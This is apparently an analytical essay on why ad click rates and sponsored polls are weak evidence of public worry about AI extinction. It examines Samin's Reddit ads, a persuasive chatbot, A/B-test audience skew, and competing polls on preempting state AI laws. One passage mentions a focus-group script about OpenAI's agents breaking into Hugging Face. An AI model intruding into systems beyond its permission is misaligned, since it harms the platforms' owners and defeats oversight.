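| Delivery | The platform shows the advertisement wherever it wins | Some kinds of people see it more than others |
| Display | It appears among other posts or beside them | Its size, position and resemblance to an ordinary post |
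| Click | The user taps on it | Worry, interest, annoyance or a slip of the thumb |
| Landing page | A website or chatbot opens | Nothing, since the click already counts |
| Later action | The user reads, argues, signs, donates or leaves | Nothing, for the same reason |

On Meta's platforms, the highest bid doesn't always win the auction, because the winner also depends on a prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025, *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*). Reddit's system may differ in its details, but Braun and Schwartz (2024, *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*) regard such predictions as part of every online advertising platform. The platform has therefore already looked for people who are likely to click before the advertiser counts the clicks.

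This selection greatly affects how often people click. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) had 1,810 Facebook users install a browser extension, which replaced targeted advertisements with untargeted ones for some of them. Clicks fell sharply among those users.

The click-through rate is also a share of showings rather than of people. In an experiment that Braun and Schwartz describe, Facebook showed a set of advertisements 533,161 times to 96,150 people, an average of 5.5 times each. At that frequency, a click-through rate of 5% would mean that 28% of the people clicked, if nobody clicked twice.

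A low cost per click mostly reflects a high click-through rate, so it adds little separate evidence of public interest. If 1,000 showings cost $5, a 5% click-through rate gives 50 clicks at $0.10 each, while a 0.5% rate gives five clicks at $1 each. Samin's groups report costs per click "as low as" $0.10 and always under $0.50, which is what a high click-through rate at ordinary prices would produce.

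### The Reddit advertisements and their benchmark

Samin runs two small nonprofits, the AI Governance and Safety Institute and the AI Safety and Governance Fund. Their advertisements are long posts explaining why AI might kill everyone. An earlier appeal on Manifund, a website where projects look for donors, gave a consistent click-through rate of 3–5%, and up to 15% for some audiences. The groups' joint website now gives a rate of about 5%, and up to 11%.

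The AI Safety and Governance Fund is more careful on its own website, where it attributes the 5% to "the best of our ads". The best of many results is partly due to luck. Suppose a group runs 20 advertisements, each with a true rate of 4%, and shows each one 500 times. The best of the 20 will typically record about 5.6%. With 10,000 showings each, it would record about 4.4%. The effect of luck therefore depends on the number of showings, which the groups don't report on their pages.

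Apart from luck, choosing the best advertisements also raises the rate because each round of testing makes the posts more clickable without changing how worried the public is. Samin says that the team began by trying out many posts on narrow audiences. Facebook has automated this process. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning (2025)* reports that, among about 35,000 advertisers using AI to write versions of their text, a model trained on people's clicks produced a click-through rate 6.7% higher than one trained only to imitate examples.

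The benchmark of 0.2–0.6% has no cited source or description of the advertisements it covers. According to the Manifund appeal, its benchmark is for Reddit's best-performing advertisements. If so, the groups are comparing their best advertisements with other people's best. But most advertisements sell something, and few are long posts. Whatever its subject, a post that resembles Reddit users' own posts may attract people who would skip an obvious advertisement.

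The word "click" may also refer to different actions. Samin's profile on the Effective Altruism Forum describes clicks that lead to a website about the technical reasons for concern. The Manifund appeal mentions people who click on an advertised post and then share it, which suggests that opening the post itself can count as a click. A reader who sees two lines of a long argument must open it to read the rest, while an advertisement for running shoes shows everything at once.

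Click rates elsewhere vary widely, as one would expect from this. *AI in disguise* covers 116 million clicks on more than 16 billion showings of display advertisements, the kind that appear beside a web page's content, a rate of about 0.7%. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 1.39% for headlines on Upworthy, a website famous for clickbait. Only 1% of the headlines reached 6%. By that standard, Samin's advertisements have a very high click rate. But Upworthy's average is itself more than double the top of the Reddit benchmark, and its stories had no single frightening subject that could explain the difference.

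A fair benchmark would be a long post about something else, from the same account and shown to the same audience. The groups may already have some of this data, because the Manifund appeal says they ran less polished, more typical advertisements to estimate how people usually vote on advertising. They put the usual share of upvotes at 5–30%, compared with about 75% for their main posts. Publishing the click rates of those plainer advertisements would show how much of the 5% click rate comes from the style.

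### Why 5% could mean almost anything

Let s be the share of viewers who are concerned about AI, a the rate at which they click, and b the rate at which everyone else does. Then

click-through rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

The advertiser sees only the total. Suppose 33% of viewers are concerned, as in the earlier example about surveys. All three of these cases produce a rate of 5%:

| Concerned people click at | Everyone else clicks at | Share of clickers who are concerned |
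|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.075% | 99% |
| 6% | 4.5% | 40% |
| 2% | 6.5% | 13% |

In the first case, nearly everyone who clicks is worried, but 85% of worried people don't click. In the second, the people who click are only slightly more worried than those who don't. In the third, most worried people avoid the advertisement, and seven out of eight people who click aren't worried.

A bigger budget would make the 5% figure more precise, but it wouldn't show which case is true. Knowing s from a poll wouldn't show which case is true either, because a and b would still be unknown. Self-selection distorts surveys too, but a survey at least records what its respondents think.

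Trends in the click rate are just as ambiguous. If the rate rises from 5% to 6%, more people may have become concerned, the same number of concerned people may have become more likely to click, or people who aren't concerned may have become more curious.

### Curiosity

In *The psychology of curiosity*, Loewenstein (1994) describes curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that arises when people notice a gap in what they know. This explains why people can be content not knowing something until they see a headline that makes them notice the gap. He also describes curiosity as intense, short-lived, linked to impulsive behaviour, and often disappointing once satisfied. Someone who clicks on an advertisement out of curiosity may close the page ten seconds later and never think about AI risk again.

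Samin seems to want advertisements and pages that make people aware of a gap in their knowledge. When a commenter on LessWrong suggested a more welcoming tone for the chatbot's website, he replied that the right feeling to create was "there is information you're missing that's important to you". This is a sensible way to get people to read an argument, but it makes their clicks poor evidence that they were already worried.

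Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021), in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, turned this account into a model in which the desire for an answer has three parts:

desire = usefulness + curiosity + motivated attention

Usefulness is how much the answer would help someone make a decision. Motivated attention is the wish to think about pleasant things and avoid unpleasant ones, so it is negative when people expect bad news. In five online experiments with 2,361 participants, the researchers offered answers with no practical use, such as the solution to a riddle or the participant's own test score. People wanted the answer more when the question seemed more important and when it had come up more recently. They also wanted their test results more when they expected good news.

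Ruth, the invented librarian who thinks there is a 20% chance of extinction from AI, sees an advertisement offering to explain why AI might kill everyone. She can't do anything about it, so usefulness is 0. If her curiosity is 2 and her dread of the answer is −3, her total is −1, and she scrolls on. Her neighbour considers the whole idea science fiction, so he feels no dread. His total is 2, and he clicks. The advertiser records interest only from the neighbour, even though Ruth is the one who is worried.

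It is unclear how many people resemble Ruth, since the experiments used riddles and test scores rather than human extinction. Some people who worry about AI may want to read about it, because they think knowing more will help them or because they find uncertainty worse than bad news. But the model is a good reason not to assume that concern always increases clicking.

The website Upworthy wrote several headlines for each story and showed them to visitors at random, which makes it possible to measure how wording affects clicks when the story stays the same. Robertson and colleagues analysed 12,448 of these experiments, with 53,699 headlines and more than 205 million showings. In a headline of average length, each negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one extra negative word would raise the average rate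 from 1.39% to about 1.42%.

The researchers had predicted that words associated with fear would also attract clicks, but headlines with more of these words got slightly fewer clicks. Headlines with more words associated with sadness got slightly more, and words associated with anger made no clear difference. The researchers used a dictionary to identify fearful words, so they would have missed a frightening headline written in calm language. Still, the result fits the idea that people sometimes avoid what scares them. Robertson and colleagues also warn that a preference for negative headlines doesn't mean that readers felt more negative.

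These effects are far too small to explain a click rate of 5% where others get 0.6%. The way a headline withholds information may matter more. One Upworthy story was about a little girl looking at cartoons of children. A headline in which the writer knew which cartoon she would pick, but still felt crushed, had a click rate of 1.10%. Another, which said her answers revealed something troubling about the world, got 0.66%. Only the first leaves readers wondering which cartoon she picked. But headlines were typically shown only about 3,800 times each, so chance could account for a good part of that gap, especially as these were the best and worst of four.

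### Engagement with advertisements that frighten people

An advertisement can get more engagement while frightening people and losing their support. The Advertising Research Foundation's *The Differential Impact of AI Salience on Advertising Engagement and Attitude* (2025) covers four studies by Sara Hanson, Jeffrey Carlson and Heather Pressler of advertisements that people could tell AI had made. These advertisements drew more comments but also caused more fear and anxiety, which made people like them less. According to the summary of *When “AI” in an Ad Helps… and When It Hurts*, a Journal of Advertising Research podcast episode with the three researchers, the advertisements also got more likes and longer comments but could weaken people's intention to act.

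None of these advertisements was about the dangers of AI, so the studies can't show how people would respond to a warning about extinction. They do give two reasons for caution about Samin's figures. People may engage with an advertisement because they object to it, and those who engage more may be less inclined to do what the advertiser wants.

Clicks don't reliably follow other kinds of engagement, such as comments. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* describes work by Anindya Ghose and colleagues, who compared advertisements made by human experts with ones that AI had edited or created. The Decoder reports that telling people about AI's involvement reduced clicks in their field test. *AI in disguise* similarly found that AI-generated images attracted more clicks than human-made ones only if they did not look like AI. An advertiser might conclude from comments that visible AI attracts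 people, but from clicks that it puts them off.

### Other reasons for clicking

Some people click because they were already worried, so their clicks are evidence of concern but don't show that the advertisement created it. The rates of 11% and 15% came from particular audiences, which the groups don't name, and Reddit lets advertisers choose people by their interests. If these audiences were people who read about AI every day, a high rate would be weak evidence of concern among the general public. The 5% rate without targeting is more useful, but "without targeting" means only that the advertiser didn't select the audience. Samin acknowledged on Manifund that social media algorithms wouldn't show the advertisements to random samples of people.

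Others click because they disagree. Samin says the advertisements and posts for the "whycare" chatbot normally ask people for their questions and counterarguments, including why they don't expect AI to kill everyone. Someone who clicks to prove the chatbot wrong adds to the click rate just as a frightened person does.

The share of upvotes is the best evidence against the idea that many of the clicks came from hostile people. Upvotes made up 75% of the votes, or three for every downvote, while the Manifund appeal says that almost all normal advertisements get more downvotes than upvotes. But people can vote without clicking and click without voting, and an upvote may mean "this is true", "this is interesting" or "more people should argue about this". The groups also report a "share rate" of 5–6%, which according to the Manifund appeal is a percentage of the people who clicked. With a click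 rate of 5%, that comes to about 0.3% of showings.

Amusement is another motive. One LessWrong commenter argued with the chatbot "just for fun", maintaining that developing AI was like playing Russian roulette with five chambers loaded rather than six. The commenter thought five was already a very good reason to stop, and so was both worried and amused, a combination that can't be seen in a click rate.

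Some clicks are accidental or come from bots, so they don't show interest. Samin's groups checked for such clicks on Twitter by running nonsensical advertisements, which no one has a good reason to click on. They found a lot of noise and moved to Reddit, which they considered less noisy. If a nonsense post on Reddit got a 1% click rate, about one percentage point of the 5% would be noise. The true amount of noise is probably smaller, since ordinary advertisements get only 0.2–0.6%, including accidental clicks. However, a long post takes up more of a phone's screen than a short one, so people may tap it by accident more often.

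### Two advertisements, two audiences

Comparing the click rates of two messages can avoid the problem of curious and accidental clicks, but only if similar people saw both. If they did, those clicks should affect both rates equally, so a rate of 6.8% for a post about extinction and 4.4% for a post about jobs would mean that extinction interests people more.

When a platform runs an A/B test, the two advertisements usually reach different kinds of people, which researchers call divergent delivery. The platform first divides users at random into those who may see advertisement A and those who may see B. Within each half, it then looks for the people most likely to respond to that advertisement.

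Braun and Schwartz came across this in 2018 while testing recruitment advertisements for the City of Detroit. They allowed Facebook to show 14 advertisements to anyone aged 18 to 40 near the city. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw advertisements for a domestic violence officer and 47.4% of those who saw advertisements for a patrol officer. Even if women clicked twice as often as men, this small gap would change the click rate by only about 3%. Braun and Schwartz are more concerned about the information that platforms use but don't report, such as what people have read, liked and searched for.

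Differences of that kind can reverse a result. Suppose people who follow AI news click on the extinction post at 8% and the jobs post at 10%, while other people click at 2% and 3%. The jobs post does better with both groups. But the platform shows the extinction post mainly to people who follow AI, who make up 80% of its audience and only 20% of the audience for the jobs post. The rates are then

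extinction: 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 2% = 6.8%

jobs: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 3% = 4.4%

and the less appealing message wins by a wide margin. Somebody who set this beside the Seismic Foundation's survey, in which messages about jobs came first and messages about extinction last, might think that people's clicks had exposed their true feelings.

Burtch and colleagues examined 181,890 A/B tests on Meta's platforms and found that in 22% of the comparisons between audiences, the audiences differed enough to matter by a common standard. They don't regard this as a fault, because an advertiser normally wants to know which advertisement will do better in everyday use, with the platform choosing the viewers, and an A/B test measures that correctly. Samin's groups can therefore trust such a test if they only want cheap clicks, but not if they want to know which argument worries people more.

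Braun and Schwartz think that advertisers cannot eliminate the problem. Burtch and colleagues reply that careful settings can greatly reduce it. Both advertisements need the same objective, audience, budget and bidding strategy, and the advertiser must set where they appear instead of leaving that to the platform. Only three tests in their main sample met the strictest version of these conditions. The researchers found 17 more from a two-year period, ran another, and saw no sign of imbalance in any of these checks. They could look for it in 72 measures, never seen by outsiders, that Meta uses to match people with advertisements.

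That is encouraging, although it rests on 21 tests, and four of the five researchers work for Meta. Nobody has published a similar check for Reddit. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) gives the most practical advice, which is to keep using A/B tests if they help but stop presenting the results as if they came from balanced experiments.

### Designs that separate curiosity from concern

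An equally intriguing advertisement on a harmless subject would show how many clicks curiosity can produce on its own. It works best with two versions of each advertisement, one that teases and one that gives the answer away. Suppose the results were as follows:

| Subject | Teasing version | Version that gives the answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI and extinction | 5% | 2% |
| Why some deep-sea animals glow | 4% | 1% |

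Teasing adds three points to the click rate for both subjects, and AI adds one point to both versions. Most of the 5% would come from the teasing, and concern could explain at most about one point, unless dread had kept some worried people from clicking. Some of that point might be interest in AI. An advertisement about AI and music production, the subject of AI Impacts' control argument, would help separate interest from worry. The platform would have to show all the versions to similar people. Braun and Schwartz point out that an unrelated advertisement isn't a neutral control, because the targeting system will look for fans of deep-sea animals just as it looks for people who fear AI. In Detroit, the audiences for two public-service advertisements meant as controls were 57.0% and 50.8% female.

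A cheaper method is to have the landing page ask every visitor how concerned about AI they had been before seeing the advertisement. If 40% of visitors had been concerned, compared with 33% of the people who saw the advertisement, concerned people were about 1.3 times as likely to click as everyone else. If 99% had been, they were about 200 times as likely. The answers would therefore distinguish the first two cases in the earlier table. However, visitors may not remember how they felt a minute earlier, and some will leave without answering. The advertiser also needs to know how concerned the viewers were, which a national poll can't show if the platform chose unusual viewers.

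A delay could also help to separate curiosity from worry. Golman and colleagues found that people wanted an answer less when more time had passed since the question came up. The advertiser could offer to send the explanation the next day instead of showing it at once, then count how many people still opened it. Curiosity about a headline should have faded by then, while real worry about AI probably wouldn't have. Busy people would also drop out, so the test would need a comparison advertisement about a harmless subject, with the same delay.

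To find out whether an advertisement makes people more concerned, an advertiser needs a control group. Some platforms can create one by running the auction as usual and then, just before the advertisement appears, replacing it with the runner-up for a randomly chosen group. The platform had picked everyone in both groups to see the advertisement, so the groups should be alike. In 3,204 such tests, Burtch and colleagues found a meaningful difference in only 0.16% of comparisons. The platform can then survey both groups, including people who saw the advertisement but never clicked.

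*Digital Public Health Interventions at Scale* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2022) combined 819 experiments of this kind on Facebook and Instagram. In the first year of COVID vaccination, 174 health organisations spent $39.4 million on the campaigns, which reached 2.1 billion people. Without the advertisements, an average of 55.7% of people gave the answer the organisations wanted, such as that vaccines were safe. The advertisements raised this by 0.55 percentage points, at a cost of about $3.41 for each person influenced. Politeness is unlikely to explain the increase, because the survey came separately from the advertisement and didn't name the health organisation.

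At $0.10 a click, Samin's advertisements would match the vaccine campaigns' cost if one in 34 clickers became more concerned and nobody else changed. They would be much better value than the campaigns if one in five did, and much worse if only one in 500 did. The click rate would be the same in all three cases. Samin acknowledges that the groups don't know how much most people change their minds, and that measuring it well would take a larger budget.

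Detecting effects as small as those of the vaccine campaigns would take a very large experiment. The average experiment had 1,861 survey responses, enough to detect a change of about six points. Detecting a change of 0.55 points would take about (6 / 0.55)², or 119, times as many responses, which is more than 200,000. Athey and colleagues addressed this by pooling hundreds of campaigns. Only 99 of the 819 experiments showed an effect at the 10% significance level, and chance alone would produce about 82. A significant result from a single campaign could therefore easily be due to chance.

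The surveys were imperfect too, because Facebook left out people in the first group who had scrolled past the advertisement too quickly to see it, but couldn't leave out the equivalent people in the second. Athey and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and other characteristics, and found the two groups similar. One of the four researchers was a Meta employee with shares in the company, another was a contractor paid by Meta, and a third had received research funding from it.

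The effects were also smaller on questions closer to action. Advertisements raised the share of people who knew how to get a vaccine by 1.23 percentage points, but the share willing to have one by only 0.10 points, which chance could easily explain. A campaign about AI could likewise teach people what superintelligence is without making them more willing to do something about it.

Advertisers can measure action directly by asking for something that takes time or money. They could count how many people go on from the landing page to write to their representative, sign a petition under their own name or donate $5. Few people would pay $5 out of curiosity about a headline. If the platform withheld the advertisement from a random group, and the advertiser could count actions in both groups, the difference would also exclude people who would have acted anyway. But these counts would miss many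 concerned people, including those with no spare money and those who, like the truck driver Ron Theusch, see nothing useful they can do. The counts would therefore give a trustworthy minimum but a very poor estimate of how many people are concerned.

### Offering people a conversation with a persuasive AI

Two sets of advertisements have invited people to talk to an AI that would try to persuade them. One was Chen and colleagues' paid offer. The other leads to Samin's "whycare" chatbot. Samin describes these advertisements as a cheap way to bring in visitors, although the team hasn't done much to optimise them.

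The click rate of about 5% that the AI Safety and Governance Fund prints beside the chatbot's ratings may not be the share of people who accept an invitation to chat, though readers could easily take it for that. About six months before Samin announced the chatbot on Manifund, the groups were already reporting click rates of 3–5% for advertisements that simply described the risk. The rate for the chatbot's own advertisements could be higher or lower.

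Neither test was designed to measure concern about persuasive AI, and clicks would be a poor measure of it because people wary of it are likely to avoid clicking. People more concerned about extinction, however, may be more likely to click. When an advertisement warns about extinction and leads to a persuasive chatbot, someone with both concerns can have reasons both to click and to avoid clicking.

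Researchers could distinguish wariness of persuasion from indifference to extinction by changing only the description of the chatbot. A random half of viewers would see an offer to talk to an AI that answers questions about extinction, and the other half would see an offer to talk to one that will try to change their mind. If the second offer got fewer clicks from similar people, wariness of persuasion would be a likely reason, though some people would find the challenge attractive. At least one visitor to Samin's website wrote on LessWrong that sensing it wanted to convince them had put their guard up. That visitor was already on the site, but if an advertisement had announced the same intention, they might have scrolled past it, and the click rate would not have distinguished them from someone who didn't care about extinction.

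## When the measuring body gains from the answers

A body that measures public concern has a conflict of interest if it gains from one result or from the responses themselves. *AI could end humanity*, the home page of the AI Safety and Governance Fund, one of Mikhail Samin's two groups, gives the 5% click rate and the chatbot's average rating just above a request for donations. A conflict of interest doesn't make the figures wrong, but a survey involves dozens of choices that honest people could make either way, and somebody who hopes for one result may make most of them in its favour without noticing.

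### What there is to gain

The most familiar gain is a result that supports a campaign or a product. The results can also attract donors or investors, who want evidence that their money will achieve something. Some surveys exist mainly to collect email addresses and other personal data. A group that builds a persuasive chatbot gains from every reply, because it can learn from the replies which arguments persuade which people.

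| Stage | Supporting a campaign or product | Attracting donors or investors | Collecting personal data | Training a better persuader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Wording that favours one policy | A scale on which most answers look like success | Details the research doesn't need | Objections rather than opinions |
| Sample | Voters whom politicians fear | Audiences that responded well before | Anyone who will sign up | People who might still change their minds |
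| Stopping point | When a majority appears | When the average is high | Never, since every name is useful | Never, since every reply is useful |
| Analysis | Adding "somewhat" to "very" | Comparing the best results with an ordinary benchmark | Little or none | Ranking arguments by how well they work |
| Publication | Only the helpful polls, just before a vote | An average without the number of responses | A count of "supporters" | Nothing that opponents could use |

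The choice of when to stop collecting data is easy to overlook, but it can produce false findings even if nobody falsifies an answer. Suppose a message has no effect, and a group plans to test it on 1,000 people but checks the results after every 200. If the group stops as soon as the difference is statistically significant, it will report an effect about 14% of the time, compared with 5% if it checks only once, at the end.

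A group that only wants names or training data doesn't need any particular result, so it has less reason to slant the questions. But people who give a campaign their details probably sympathise with it already, which biases its sample.

### A chatbot that persuades, records and raises money

Samin's "whycare" chatbot can benefit his groups in three of these ways. It argues for their cause, its ratings appear in their fundraising appeals, and it collects visitors' ages, professions and objections. Samin has said the chatbot asks about age and profession so that it can suit its explanations to the visitor and so that the team can see how people from different backgrounds respond to each argument. He has also said he is slightly more interested in what convinces visitors than in what they are curious about.

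There is a good case for working this way, because it is hard to explain a danger well without knowing what people misunderstand about it. Michael Dickens, who planned to donate to the project, wrote on Manifund that there wasn't much data on which messages were most effective. According to AIGSI × AISGF, nobody receives a salary, including people who work full time, and all the money goes on advertisements, running language models, and copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for influential people. The groups describe the chatbot's arguments as valid and rigorous. Samin also rejected a suggestion that the website should present itself as interested in visitors' opinions, partly because that would be misleading, so the chatbot does not pose as a survey.

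Working without pay removes one motive for bias. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, an article about health research, argues that commercial sponsorship and payments to researchers are among the conflicts with the strongest evidence of harm, whereas everybody has beliefs and professional interests. But Samin's groups still need donations to expand, and people who have worked unpaid on a project may be especially reluctant to conclude that it failed.

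The same people write the arguments, choose the rating scale, decide which ratings to display and ask for the money, which is a problem even though most of their choices are defensible individually. The joint website calls the ratings from advertisement visitors "more representative", which is probably true, but Samin separated them out after the overall average had fallen. The website has a note about a 0 from someone who already agreed, but none about the high ratings Samin knew had come from such people. The Fund's home page gives the average without mentioning that it covers only the first 24 ratings.

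Before the project began, Samin told Dickens that surveys on the website wouldn't be very informative because of selection effects. That warning doesn't appear beside the ratings on either website, where donors would need it. Donors do notice such figures. One reader called the advertisements' cost per click and share rate a very good deal, while allowing for uncertainty and self-promotion, and intended to fund work of this kind. When another participant in a Manifund funding round criticised Samin for donating to his own project, Samin replied that $700 meant seven thousand people clicking on a website about the risk. He evidently believes his figures, so he probably isn't exaggerating deliberately, but wishful thinking may still affect them.

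Using the responses to improve the chatbot creates the same problem as choosing the most clickable advertisements, because the ratings can rise even if visitors leave no more worried than before. To check whether worry has increased, the team would need a measure that it never used to choose the wording, such as a question about concern that another organisation asks a week later.

### Testing messages to find a winner

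The joint website claims that "our side wins" when both sides can present their arguments. The chatbot can't test this because it presents only one side. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that heard both sides. After the first round, the research firm rewrote the script arguing for safety rules, replacing warnings from technology executives with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It reported "a sizable persuasive effect". The firm judged the opposing script full of weak arguments, but mentions no attempt to strengthen it. Improving only one script can produce a persuasive message, but it can't show which side has the better case. The firm's summary doesn't name a sponsor.

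In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI. Polls can also help raise money for this work. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Nadel (2025) asked for $52,747 to test messages, and began the appeal by pointing out that polls consistently show majorities worried about AI.

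Industry groups test messages too. TechNet, which lobbies for technology companies, asked half the voters in one poll whether they agreed that "individual states" should not be able to control AI development for the whole country. The other half saw "large states like California or Texas" instead. Naming the states seems to have backfired, since 23% disagreed with that version, compared with 17% for the other.

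### Two polls on overriding state laws

That experiment was part of a poll about federal preemption, in which Congress overrides state laws. In November 2025, Congress was considering whether to stop states from regulating AI. The Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage and family life, opposed the idea, while TechNet wanted a single national standard. Each had a poll that supported its position. The institute had *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025), and TechNet had its *National Tracking Poll* (2025).

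| | Institute for Family Studies | TechNet |
|---|---|---|
| Polling company | YouGov | Morning Consult |
| Date | Released 21 November | Interviews 22–24 November |
| Question | Should Congress add a provision to a military spending bill that would block states from regulating AI? | Would you prefer a single national development policy or 50 states mandating their own? |
| Result | Oppose 57%, support 19%, unsure 24% | National policy 71%, states 29% |
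| Result after hearing arguments | Not asked | National policy 75%, states 25% |

Both sides could claim three-quarters of the public. TechNet had its 75%, and the Institute's poll found 57% opposed to the provision and 19% in favor, so 75% of those who took a side opposed it.

These results are compatible, because a voter can want one national policy and still object to Congress blocking state laws before that policy exists. If both polls are accurate for the same voters, at least 28% of them (71 + 57 − 100) hold both views.

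Each question left out something that would have made it harder to give the answer the sponsor wanted. The Institute's question didn't mention national rules that might replace the state ones. It also described the proposal as attached to a military spending bill, a tactic some people would dislike whatever the provision said. TechNet's question didn't mention that a national policy might cancel protections people already had, and it offered no "don't know" option. It also came after three questions about the race with other countries and a statement praising a single national standard.

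TechNet's respondents then rated eight more statements, none of which argued for state laws. They read the case for the states only once, in a single sentence of a later question. When TechNet repeated the original question, support for a national policy had risen four points, which is a small gain from so much one-sided argument. TechNet (2025) put the higher figure in the headline of its press release.

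Both sponsors also overstated their results. In TechNet's poll, 68% of respondents agreed that state and local authorities may lack the necessary knowledge and "should not set national security standards" for AI. TechNet's press release left out the word "national", which turned a fairly obvious statement into a rejection of state safety rules. The Institute for Family Studies wrote that majorities in every demographic group and across parties opposed preemption, but only 43% of Trump voters were opposed, with 25% in favour and 32% unsure. The Institute also counts a September poll among its three on preemption. In that poll, voters chose between making chatbots safer for children and helping the AI industry with subsidies or measures such as preemption. They preferred protecting children by nine to one, which is weak evidence about who they think should write the rules.

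The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which had less to gain from the answers, found some support for both sides. In early 2026, it asked 1,330 adults who should take the lead on regulating AI. The federal government was chosen by 52% and the states by 15%, while 33% were not sure. Among those who chose, 78% preferred the federal government, so TechNet's 71% was not inflated by that standard. But wanting the federal government to lead doesn't mean wanting to forbid anyone else to act, and neither sponsor can count the third who were unsure as supporters.

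The two sides had already produced competing polls in spring 2025. In *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, the chief executive of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said Americans "hate" the idea of banning state AI laws. In June, TechNet reported that 69% of voters thought a patchwork of state laws would entrench the biggest AI developers. Polls on other policies have conflicted in similar ways. *A review of public opinion towards alcohol controls in Australia* describes high support for a tax on ready-mixed drinks when the question mentioned preventing cancer and heart disease, but equally high opposition when the question presented an unspecified "wider and more comprehensive" policy as the alternative.

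Claims about public demand can also help create it. In November 2025, Build American AI began a $10 million campaign for national AI rules. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes the group as an offshoot of a pro-AI political fund. Its director cited "broad public demand", and the campaign planned to organise 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices that week, according to Newsio (2025). The number of calls would partly reflect the campaign's budget as well as public opinion.

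### Campaigners, companies and their polls

Guardrails Action, which campaigns for strong AI regulation, worked with the polling firm Data for Progress to survey more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. Common Dreams reports that about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who received money from political funds backed by AI companies. Guardrails Action's director used the results to warn candidates against taking such money. Demand Progress asked the same kind of question in a December 2025 poll by Tavern Research. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* reports that 61% of Democrats and 68% of independents said they would be less likely to support a Democrat in Congress who backed a ban on state AI laws.

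As in Graham and Coppock's examples, people who would never have voted for the candidate can say "less likely" just to show that they dislike AI companies. A warning based on the figure can still influence politicians who believe it, whether or not anyone's vote would change.

The AI Policy Institute polled voters in closely contested districts and states. Its *New Polling* puts support for regulation in toss-up House districts at 81%, with 8% preferring none, and quotes an AI Policy Network official calling for legislation "now". These districts are a sensible choice for a campaign because their representatives are most at risk of losing their seats, but they aren't a national sample. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, lists the institute's earlier results alongside other polls that favour regulation. Such a collection can mislead even when every figure is accurate, if polls are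 included only because they help the cause.

AI companies don't all want the same poll results. Anthropic sponsored a Massachusetts poll in which 75% of voters supported a proposed state bill to regulate AI, and GBH (2026) notes that the company has long favoured more oversight than many of its competitors have. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that political funds backed by Meta, OpenAI and others accuse safety campaigners of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Readers therefore need to know which company paid for a poll.

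Companies also use surveys to guide their products and policies. Tahaei and colleagues cite research by Groves and colleagues that criticises labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic for often putting business interests ahead of society's needs when consulting the public, and for being unclear about their methods. A company that surveys its own users also misses people who don't use its products. In the Annenberg survey, 16% of adults had not used AI in the past month, and some of them may have avoided it because it worries them.

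### Whether sponsorship shows in the numbers

In the Guardrails Action poll, 65%, 61% and 60% of voters in the three states agreed that AI could eventually pose a risk to the survival of humanity. The average, 62%, is almost the same as Politico's 63%, so there is no obvious sign that the sponsor raised it, though differences between the polls could have hidden a sponsor effect or cancelled each other out. The words "could eventually" cover even a very small risk, and acquiescence may have added to the total, so the Guardrails wording should have produced a higher figure than Politico's. Likely voters in three Midwestern states may also differ from American adults in general.

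Elections make sponsor effects measurable because polls can be compared with the results. According to Silver Bulletin's *Why you should mostly ignore "internal polls"*, polls that presidential campaigns commission and release favor the sponsoring candidate by about 3 points on average. HuffPost's *Dueling Partisan Polls Confirm A Toss-Up In Illinois Senate Race* cites research by Charles Franklin that found a similar lean in partisan polls from 2000 to 2002.

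Selective publication could produce most of that even if no question were biased. Suppose a campaign commissions five unbiased polls of 600 people each, and its candidate has 50% support. Each poll has a standard error of about 2 points. The best of five results is typically 1.16 standard errors above the truth, so a campaign that released only its best poll would typically overstate its support by about 2.4 points.

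The error can be much larger in a single race. In the 2026 Democratic primary for a Michigan Senate seat, surveys affiliated with Abdul El-Sayed's campaign gave him a double-digit lead, but he won by one point. Washington Monthly (2026) adds that several independent polls also showed a large lead. It suggests that these pollsters may have adjusted or withheld results that didn't fit the apparent consensus. If so, a sponsored poll can distort the independent polls that people use to check it.

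Respondents' knowledge of the sponsor seems to matter less. *The Impact of Partisan Sponsorship on Political Surveys* reports three experiments that varied whether people learned of a partisan sponsor. The researchers expected dramatic effects but found only minor ones. Bias is therefore more likely to come from the sponsor's choices before and after the interviews than from respondents trying to please or punish the sponsor.

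Research on health has found much bigger differences. *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* found that articles on common drinks were about four to eight times more likely to favour the sponsor's financial interests if industry had paid for all of the research than if it had paid for none. The article on nonfinancial interests adds that industry funding is linked to favourable results even among studies with sound methods, possibly because sponsors influence which questions researchers ask and whether they report all their results. These companies were selling products, so the size of the effect may not carry over to campaign groups, but anyone who pays for a survey can influence it in the same two ways.

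No election will measure how many people truly worry about extinction, so nobody can calculate a similar error for AI polls. A 3-point lean would also be hard to distinguish from the effects of different wording. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters called extinction from AI likely, while 63% in Politico's saw at least a moderate risk, a gap of 36 points.

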